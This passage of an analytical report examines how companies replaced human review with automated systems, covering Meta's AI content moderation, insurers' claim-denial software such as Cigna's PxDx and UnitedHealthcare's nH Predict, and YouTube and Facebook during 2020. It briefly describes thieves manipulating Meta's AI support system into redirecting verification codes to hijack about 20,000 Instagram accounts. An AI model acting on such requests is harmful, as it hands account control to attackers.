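On March 19, 2026, Meta announced a larger shift, to enforcement led by AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) said the company would switch only when the software had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". People would still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the most consequential decisions, including the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* reported that Meta also planned to rely less on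 the outside vendors whose staff review posts. The company planned to deploy the new systems over "the next few years". Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta hadn't said how many contract jobs would be cut.

On June 25, 2026, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had sped up its plans and that language models had already replaced about half of its human review requests. Meta planned to reduce human involvement further by the end of the year, by more than 90% for some types of content.

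News sites that relayed the report disagree about the date of the 50% figure. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出*, from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網, and *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, both date it to "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because Meta was still describing the new systems as an experiment in March 2026. The confusion may have arisen because language models had been clearing parts of the review queue since 2025.

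Social Media Today (2026) also reported the figures differently, attributing the 50% to Meta itself and applying the 90% to all of its content. A headline about "90% automation" could describe either of two outcomes in the running example. If software takes over half of the 20,000 daily reviews, coverage rises from 80% to 90%. If it takes over 90% of them, coverage reaches 98%.

Older claims about Meta have the same ambiguity. *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*, an article about job losses in Barcelona from the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Gia Lai, attributes to Meta the claim that AI already handled about 90% of moderation work. The claim is poorly sourced, but even if accurate, it wouldn't contradict the later Financial Times report, which concerns only the work that reached a person. Most moderation work may never have reached one.

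People who spoke to the Financial Times said the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its spending on AI. Meta denied that the purpose was to save money and said it was trying to enforce its rules better. An investigation for Reuters by Katie Paul gives some reason to doubt that denial. Meta confirmed that it had run a company-wide restructuring, Project OT, which it said focused on cutting costs, redesigning teams and moving staff to new priorities. In the most drastic scenarios, some teams would have shrunk by up to 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 and dropped plans for a second round. Meta didn't name the teams in those scenarios, so Project OT shows that the company was under cost pressure but doesn't link that pressure to any moderation threshold.

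Human review at Meta fell after new models arrived, which favors the company's account that better models, rather than tighter budgets, explain the drop. Employees' reports about checks on the software favor the budget explanation. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays internal complaints that Meta was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism. In its March announcement, it had promised to continuously evaluate every deployed model, and it could answer the complaint about measurement by publishing the results.

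During the rollout, Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. A change of model calls for a new test, as a change of threshold does. The models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers, and they have fewer new decisions to learn from as people review fewer posts.

### What an average from Meta's own tests can show

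Meta has defended the change by saying that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they enforce the rules and find 10% more actual violations. In June it described these figures as results of initial tests since March, and in November a spokesperson said they came from "the latest tests". If both statements rest on the same tests, the figures don't cover changes Meta has made since June. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), the reports and statements it consulted don't describe how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and nobody independent has verified the results.

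If the figures are accurate, they are evidence for automation. A lower confidence threshold can't produce both gains at once, so the software must be better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Meta should therefore probably have people review fewer cases.

An average can't show which cases, though. The invented figures below produce the same 13% improvement.

| Type of case | Share of cases | People's error rate | Software's error rate |
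|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases | 80% | 8% | 5% |
| Hard cases, such as satire in a less common language | 20% | 18% | 23.5% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

Automating everything reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. Automating only the common cases reduces it further, to 7.6%, because people are better at the hard ones. At $2 a review, automating the hard cases too makes sense only if an average mistake costs less than about $36. A company that looked only at the 13% overall drop in errors would automate the hard cases too, and might never notice that decisions on them had become worse. This is coverage creep even though the software is better than people on average.

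Meta's own results suggest that the improvement varies. In early tests, its systems for adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced mistakes by over 60%. The average reduction was 13%, so if Meta measured mistakes in the same way throughout, they must have fallen by less than 13%, or even increased, in some other area. The case for keeping human reviewers is strongest in such areas. The average also doesn't show that Meta met its standard from March, which required the software to do better in all of its tests.

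The result also depends on which people Meta compared the software with. In its March announcement, Meta described comparing a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but its later statements refer only to "humans". Experienced staff with several minutes for each post would probably make far fewer mistakes than contractors working through a long queue. If Meta tested the software against hurried reviewers, the result supports replacing that kind of review but doesn't show that software is better than careful review.

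Some of Meta's other early results do not measure the effect of replacing reviewers. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no existing review team had caught. It added checks where there were none, so arguments about reviewers' accuracy do not count against it. User reports of high-profile impersonation also fell by 80%. This may well mean there was less impersonation, but reports would also fall if reporting became harder or users gave up on it.

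Tests on past cases also give little indication of how a system will handle people who are trying to fool it. Social Media Today describes an exploit in which thieves got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support system to send verification codes to a different email address. Meta said it had fixed the flaw. This system handled account support, but tests of moderation systems have the same limitation. A test made up of ordinary requests would show a low average error rate and probably miss such a weakness, which attackers can exploit thousands of times once they find it.

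The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked for better evidence within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They urged Meta to publish its test results, showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and to regularly audit how the models actually perform. The audits could settle whether software should decide the newly automated cases only if they covered those cases separately, by language and type of content, and compared the software's decisions with human decisions on the same posts.

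### What employees and users reported in November

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who described "skeleton teams" in content moderation. Later articles differ on how deep the cuts were. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from bdnews24, reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, and Infobae also reports that teams shrank to a half or a third of their former size. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams kept two-thirds or half of their staff. The deeper cuts are more likely because two of the three articles report them, but all three describe only some teams.

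The employees said that the automated systems often misunderstand context, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to reach anyone who can reverse a mistake, even when they know someone at the company. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees can see changes that outsiders can't, but they were anonymous, their colleagues had lost jobs, and people who handle complaints see mostly failures. Their accounts are good evidence that appeals became harder to resolve, but weaker evidence that the overall error rate rose.

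They also pointed out that AI acts much faster than a person, so each fault affects more users. An average error rate doesn't reflect this either. Human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so a user who appeals may well get a reviewer who sees the post differently. A model that misreads a Turkish phrase will misread it in every post until someone notices, and fewer people are now able to notice.

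Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025, which is nearly five times as many a month. The bdnews24 article exaggerates the rise by comparing the 210 with the full 657. One organization documented all these cases, and it may have found more because it looked harder or because more people had heard of it. The count doesn't show that each decision was wrong or that software made it.

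The group's figures on appeals are more directly relevant to human review. Users reportedly appealed in 296 cases, but only 98 of those cases had a documented response, and nobody knows how many of the responses came from a person. In June 2026 the Oversight Board had recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts, more effective appeals, and human review of difficult cases.

### Automating product risk reviews

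Meta has also automated reviews of its own products. Staff used to assess new and changed features for possible harm to privacy, children's safety and other areas, and product teams needed their approval to release them. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (republished by WYSU, 2025). NPR linked the plan to a push to move faster in competition with TikTok, OpenAI, Snap and others, so the pressure was speed more than the cost of reviewers' wages.

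Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation from 2020 to 2022, told NPR that automation could make these reviews more efficient. But Krieger warned that if Meta pushed it too far, "inevitably the quality of review and the outcomes are going to suffer" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Krieger made this prediction before anyone could have measured the results.

A random audit works less well for reviews of new product features than for decisions about posts. A platform makes decisions about millions of posts a day, so a sample of 10,000 gives a useful estimate of the error rate. It launches far fewer features, and one badly assessed feature may affect hundreds of millions of people before its harm becomes clear. If one launch in 500 causes serious harm, an audit of 100 would most likely find nothing. Meta would therefore have to choose which features people review mainly by how much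 harm each could do, and a model's confidence that a feature is safe would be a poor reason to skip human review.

### TikTok's job cuts and the EU's automation labels

TikTok is reducing its moderation staff too. In July 2026, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), it announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation. It had already made several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. TikTok said the Dublin plan was a move to adopt "the latest technological innovations", and also referred to "business partnerships", which could mean moving some of the work to contractors.

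Job cuts are therefore an uncertain guide to how much people review. If a contractor in another country takes over the work, people may look at as many videos as before. In 2025, Meta ended a contract with Telus in Barcelona, and 2,059 people stood to lose their jobs. According to Báo Gia Lai, Meta said that ending the contract didn't reduce its capacity to moderate content. Neither company's job losses show how many cases people stopped seeing, or how much time the remaining reviewers have for each one.

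Data published under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, offer a more direct measure. Very large platforms must report on their moderation twice a year, and Meta moved its own integrity reports to the same schedule in 2026. Platforms also send the European Commission a *statement of reasons* when they remove a post or otherwise restrict content or an account. In the Commission's public database, each statement has one label for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

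Two platforms can label the same process differently. If a moderator decides that an image breaks the rules and software later removes 10,000 copies of it, one company might call those removals fully automated, while another might call them partly automated because a person judged the original. It is also unclear how to label 50 suggested removals that a reviewer approves with a single click, and calling them partly automated may hide how little the reviewer checked. Comparing platforms is therefore risky. Following one platform over time is safer, provided that it hasn't changed its definitions.

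The database also can't be used to measure coverage, because it records restrictions and leaves out posts that stayed up. Suppose software removes 900 posts and people remove 100 after user reports, so that 90% of the removals are fully automated. If the company then reviews only half as many reports, people remove 50 posts, and the automated share rises to about 95% even though the software still removes 900. The 50 harmful posts that stay up don't appear in the database. A regulator who wanted to detect the first saving proposed in Facebook's 2019 note would have to ask each platform how many user reports it received and how many of them a person opened.

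## Litigation, inquiries and reporting on health insurance claims

A health insurer's mistakes should be easier to trace than a social media company's, because the insurer sends a letter with each refusal and the patient can appeal. But most don't, and the insurer saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody challenges. The evidence on how insurers automate these decisions comes mainly from leaked records, a Senate inquiry and unfinished lawsuits.

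### From a request to a denial

Insurers check medical care at two points. *Prior authorization* is the insurer's approval before the care takes place, and a *claim* is a request for payment afterwards. In a typical system, software compares each request with the insurer's rules, approves some immediately and passes the others to a nurse or another clinician. If that person can't approve the request, it goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer. Many states require a medical director to review any refusal on medical grounds.

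This section calls the share of cases that software settles alone the "automated share", because insurers use "coverage" to mean what a plan will pay for. Insurers track this share because staff time is expensive. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, that processing a single denial can cost a few hundred dollars.

For *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. These are the three largest providers of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health insurance program for older Americans. The government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they keep what they don't spend on care. According to the report, CVS's software approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests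 for surgery and other procedures in 2022, but only 11% of requests about admission to a facility or length of stay.

### Wrong approvals and wrong denials

The gap between 76% and 11% makes sense given who bears the loss from a mistake. The insurer pays when software approves care that a reviewer would have refused. But if software wrongly refuses care, the patient pays or goes without, and the insurer learns of the mistake only through an appeal.

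In October 2022, CVS estimated that software could approve up to 174,000 inpatient admissions and save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 per admission. It also estimated that denying 225,000 requests for inpatient admission had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per denial. At those averages, automatically approving one request that a reviewer would have denied would cancel the staff savings from about 145 automated approvals.

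CVS had tested this trade-off in 2019 with a model that predicted which admissions its staff would approve. It ran the model on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests at two settings. The stricter setting had a "mistake" rate of 1.5% and a net saving of about $3.6 million, while the looser one had a rate of 2.1% and a net loss of more than $400,000. This follows the threshold rule but includes only the insurer's losses, because CVS counted as mistakes only approvals that its staff thought they should have refused, not wrongful denials.

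At the stricter setting, the mistake rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions and 5.2% for admissions to facilities that care for patients after a hospital stay. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2.0% of admissions to these facilities, compared with 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions. CVS first used the model to decide admissions in May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

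Cost pressure can increase human review when a review is likely to end in a denial. In March 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward". An insurer guided by its own costs will tend to automate too few approvals and too many denials.

CVS still cut back on reviewers. In January 2019 it expected requests for procedures in its Medicare division to grow by 16% that year, while the clinical team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests unless software decided a larger share. CVS planned to automate approvals so that people could concentrate on procedures with a "significant" chance of denial. However, it told the subcommittee that it introduced this system only in August 2020 and for a limited range of procedures.

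It is sensible to send reviewers the cases where they are most likely to change the outcome, but doing so can also influence their decisions. In January 2022, a senior CVS employee's list of goals included the "MD referral rate", the share of requests that staff passed on to doctors. The employee's boss replied by email that the aim was to cut "unnecessary" referrals. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations read the email as tying success to how often the doctors denied requests. By that measure, a referral looks unnecessary if the doctor approves the request.

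### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna, another large insurer, also found a way to deny claims at little cost. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

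According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna gave its directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

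This was an extreme form of nominal review, because each denial carried a doctor's name but the decision had come from the matching list. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Muney also explained why Cigna wanted PxDx. Many small claims cost more to review than to pay, so Cigna had paid them without review. In 2014, for example, it was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's file. Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $300, reviewing those claims would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the saving.

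Cigna replaced automatic payment of claims for some conditions with automatic denial. The automated share of these claims didn't rise, because no person had been reviewing them before, but patients rather than the company now paid for the software's mistakes. A regulator who tracked only how many claims people reviewed would have seen no change, or even an apparent increase, because a doctor now signed the denials.

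Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", but declined to give details. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from receiving care. Muney defended the denials as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna had a right to refuse, some of them for unnecessary or harmful care. A matching list may be accurate for simple tests, and 1.2 seconds per case doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

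Patients later sued Cigna in California. As The Hospitalist reported, they allege that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state regulations require.

### UnitedHealthcare's tests and its rising denial rate

The Senate inquiry concentrated on *post-acute care*, which patients receive after a hospital stay. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home.

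Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. Its denial rate for all prior authorization requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a regulator who saw only the overall rate would have missed the increase in post-acute denials.

UnitedHealthcare was testing new software during the same period. In March 2021, an internal committee heard about a model that sorted requests into those the software could approve and those it would send to staff. It took account of how often the company denied a service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much staff time an automatic approval would save. According to the minutes of an April meeting, tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee accepted the explanation that reviewers were now finding evidence against approval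 that the original review had missed.

At the April meeting the committee also approved a second tool, which points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's records and had cut review time in tests by six to ten minutes per case. In May, members raised concerns about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran Medicare Advantage. They tentatively approved the first model and agreed to consider later whether to send some of its automatic decisions to staff instead.

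The committee's minutes are consistent with cost-cutting, but also with better review. If software helps a nurse find an important record sooner, the nurse can work faster and make better decisions. The committee was also willing to consider moving cases back to people. But the explanation it accepted covers only missed reasons to deny. A fair test would also look for missed reasons to approve, for example by having other doctors decide the same requests without the software.

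In emails from December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed the high number of successful appeals over post-acute care. They wanted to make "the correct decision early in the process", and asked whether machine learning could flag cases similar to those that patients had appealed. The emails describe this only as an idea under discussion. Better first decisions would help patients, but a company that took extra care only with denials it expected patients to appeal would have fewer decisions reversed while its other wrong denials stayed hidden.

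### What could have caused the increase

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that denials rose while UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews, but did not establish that automation caused the rise. The insurers told the subcommittee that their software could only approve requests and that people made the final denials on medical grounds. The subcommittee suspected that the software influenced those people, but called the denial rates troubling whether the software or the people were responsible.

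Comparing the three insurers helps to narrow down the cause. The table shows their denial rates in 2019 and 2022.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% |

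UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose much faster than the other insurers' for all three types of facility, so industry-wide changes can't explain most of the increase. The subcommittee drew attention to naviHealth, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare that manages post-acute care and uses an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times higher in 2022 than in 2019. The subcommittee described 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing this care.

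The naviHealth algorithm doesn't fully explain UnitedHealthcare's additional denials between 2019 and 2022. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell slightly. According to a sworn company statement in a later lawsuit, naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Those facilities account for about 40% of UnitedHealthcare's additional denials.

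The timing is also unclear. According to UnitedHealth's court filings, naviHealth began working for these plans in July 2019, whereas the subcommittee describes a transfer of post-acute care in 2021. Both may be right if naviHealth took over the work in stages, but that would make it harder to match the rise in denials to a single change.

Humana's records suggest that people can deny more requests without new software. In late 2021, Humana trained more than 100 reviewers on long-term acute care hospitals, using materials that stressed how expensive these hospitals were. The denial rate rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. The rate had been 57.3% in 2019, before Humana relaxed its requirements during the pandemic, so much of the increase was a return to normal. The subcommittee found no documents that tied the increase to predictive software.

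### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarizes the complaint, which alleges that the nH Predict tool compares each patient with a database of six million others to estimate how long the patient should need care, and that this estimate determines when UnitedHealthcare stops paying. Lokken, who was 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying while he still needed therapy and rejected his appeal, and that about a year of further care cost him $150,000.

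The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the algorithm's predictions. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length.

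How strict such a target would be depends on how managers applied it. The Senate subcommittee obtained a naviHealth document that predicted a stay of 16.6 days for one patient, and 1% of that is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, employees would have had almost no freedom to disagree with the software. If it applied to an average, they could have let one patient stay longer by moving another out sooner. Either way, a person would still have handled every patient, but the software would largely have determined the total number of days. The target would also have made the predictions look accurate, because a stay tends to end when the insurer stops paying.

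UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides what the company will pay for. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, use the tool to plan care and can approve a stay but can't deny one. If they can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, they pass the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's own clinical information. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

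This account could be true even if the alleged target existed. Coordinators choose which cases reach a doctor, and a target for length of stay would give them a reason to refer patients who stayed longer than predicted. The doctors' review would be real if they had time to read the records and often approved the longer stay, but nominal if they signed denials as quickly as Cigna's directors reportedly did. The number of cases each doctor decides in a day and the share they approve would help to show which it was.

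An internal presentation from January 2022 seems to conflict with the company's position. It described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

No court has settled this dispute. Clough's *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025) reports that on February 13, 2025, a federal judge allowed the contract claims to go ahead but dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

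The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) decided in March what evidence the plaintiffs can see. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on the design and use of nH Predict, any savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its AI review board. It must also provide records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the 1% target existed and whether managers enforced it. The company doesn't have to produce the algorithm's source code, data or rules. The order cites the Senate report's figures as a reason to give the plaintiffs these documents, but it doesn't find that nH Predict caused the denials, and it defers the question of whether the tool decides payment.

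That answer is unlikely to come soon. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The parties were still filing motions in August 2026, including UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). Even a verdict may not reveal how many denials were wrong, because whether a company kept its promise about who decides is a separate question from whether its decisions were correct.

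### What successful appeals show about other denials

The best-known figure in the Lokken case is an alleged error rate of 90%, which is the share of challenged denials that the company reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the company has reversed fewer than two in every 1,000 denials, and the error rate among the roughly 998 that patients did not appeal is unknown.

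The 0.2% appeal rate may not apply to Medicare Advantage patients, who appeal far more often. In a PBS News report, Rogin gave the same rate, based on federal data on more than 49 million health insurance denials in 2021. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.4 million of more than 46 million requests. Patients appealed just under 10% of the denials, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives figures for 2023, and ProPublica reported figures from a congressional committee for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. The last column multiplies the appeal rate by the reversal rate.

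| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, if appealed | Reversed, out of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2022 | Just under 10% | Over 80% | About 8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | About 12% | Over 80% | About 10% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | About 20% | About 80% | About 16% |
| nH Predict, as alleged | About 0.2% | About 90% | About 0.2% |

If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of 2023 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. For nH Predict, the range is 0.2% to nearly 100%.

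Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the reversal rate probably overstates how many unappealed denials were wrong. Some reversals rest on new information, so the original denial may have been reasonable given what the reviewer had. The subcommittee suggested that the rate may also be high because insurers reverse sound denials to keep them away from the independent reviewer, where a loss can lower a plan's published quality rating.

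Appeals also miss mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose claim went through PxDx, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had found that he was deficient. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. If van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal, the denial would have counted as correct.

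Checking a sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, gives a better estimate of how many are wrong. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that 13% of the denied requests in a 2019 sample had met Medicare's rules. That is far below 80% or 90%, but the figures are compatible. If the 13% still held in 2022, 13 of every 100 denials were wrong and appeals reversed about eight. Even if all eight reversals were justified, five of the other 92 denials were wrong. The 13% figure covers many kinds of care and can't be applied directly to nH Predict or PxDx.

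HEALTH CARE un-covered also cites a federal review of skilled nursing denials, in which about 95% of appealed denials ended in approval. Plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials for requests that naviHealth processed. The two rates are so close that they provide little evidence about whether naviHealth made worse decisions than others, but they suggest that more appeals would have uncovered more mistakes. If patients had already appealed most of the wrong denials, we would expect the weaker appeals to fail more often. Cigna's figures also suggest this, because its members appealed twice the share of denials that Medicare Advantage patients did overall in 2022 and still won about 80% of the time.

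Appeals at these rates do little to make wrong denials expensive for insurers. An insurer that saved the same amount on each denial and reversed 8% of them would keep 92% of the savings, however many of the remaining denials were wrong.

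## Before-and-after comparisons where human review was removed or outpaced

Appeals show little about unchallenged denials, but they are more informative when an organization suddenly changes how much people review, because a jump in reversals gives some idea of what the reviewers had been catching. Human review changed sharply at the social media companies that sent their moderators home in 2020, at Michigan's unemployment agency, in an Australian welfare debt scheme, and at a software company that told its engineers to double their output. Other things also changed in every case, which limits what the comparisons can prove.

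### YouTube removes videos without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and people then decide what to do with them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in March 2020, the company let the software remove videos without human review, though it expected this to take down more harmless ones. The alternative it saw was to remove only as many videos as the remaining reviewers could check, which would have left more harmful ones up.

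A pandemic rather than a budget caused this episode, so it can help show what happens when companies cut review, but not why they do it. The table combines figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and an earlier Tubefilter article on late 2019.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, out of appeals | Reinstated, out of removals |
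|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |

The first row is the least reliable, because Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a later correction to the appeals data for that quarter.

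Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the share of removals that users appealed rose only slightly, from 2.7% to 2.9%, but appeals succeeded twice as often. The second quarter's average also understates how often the extra removals were reversed. If 6.1 million of that quarter's removals were as accurate as the first quarter's, the other 5.3 million led to 120,000 reinstatements, or 2.3%, more than three times the earlier rate. This estimate is rough because some of the 6.1 million would also have lost human review.

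It may still be too low. YouTube decided not to issue strikes, which count against a channel, for most videos that software removed without review. This was sensible, but it gave users less reason to appeal. However, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals, so it may have settled more of them within the quarter. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that a reinstatement can relate to a removal in an earlier quarter.

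YouTube also set its software to remove more content related to violent extremism and child safety, knowingly accepting lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The extra mistakes therefore come from this change as well as from missing reviewers. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because a company that loses its reviewers has to decide what the software does with doubtful cases.

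Part of the rise in removals may have had nothing to do with moderation. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* reports that YouTube also said people stuck at home were making more videos, but wouldn't say how many more. The 87% increase was also measured from a low first quarter. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives almost 9 million removals for the second quarter of 2019, which makes the increase over a year 27%. More uploads could explain extra removals, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why half of the appeals succeeded.

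YouTube later published its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. According to BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*, that share was steady over the six quarters to the end of 2020. So viewers' exposure didn't noticeably fall when removals nearly doubled, perhaps because the extra removals only kept pace with extra uploads, or because many of the removed videos were harmless or had few viewers. Exposure didn't noticeably rise either, so YouTube could fairly say that the software had protected viewers while the reviewers were away.

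In September 2020, YouTube began to bring back more human reviewers. Tubefilter (2020) quotes Neal Mohan, then the chief product officer, describing the software as less precise than people. YouTube restored review within about six months, apparently without an order from a regulator. This reversal is weak evidence against the budget explanation because YouTube, unlike companies that cut review to save money, had not chosen to lose its reviewers. Two years later, Google (2022) reported about 5.6 million removals a quarter, half of the 2020 peak, and said rule-breaking videos drew 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

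### Facebook takes less action where it needed people

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, and some kinds of enforcement fell sharply. The table shows how many pieces of content it acted on, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| Type of content | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
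|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, attributed the falls in the first two rows to the shortage of reviewers and the rise in hate speech removals to better software in English, Spanish and Burmese. Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) adds two reasons why missing reviewers mattered so much. Graphic material is hard to review at home with family nearby, and software can apply one reviewer's decision to many copies of the same image, so one missing decision may leave many posts up.

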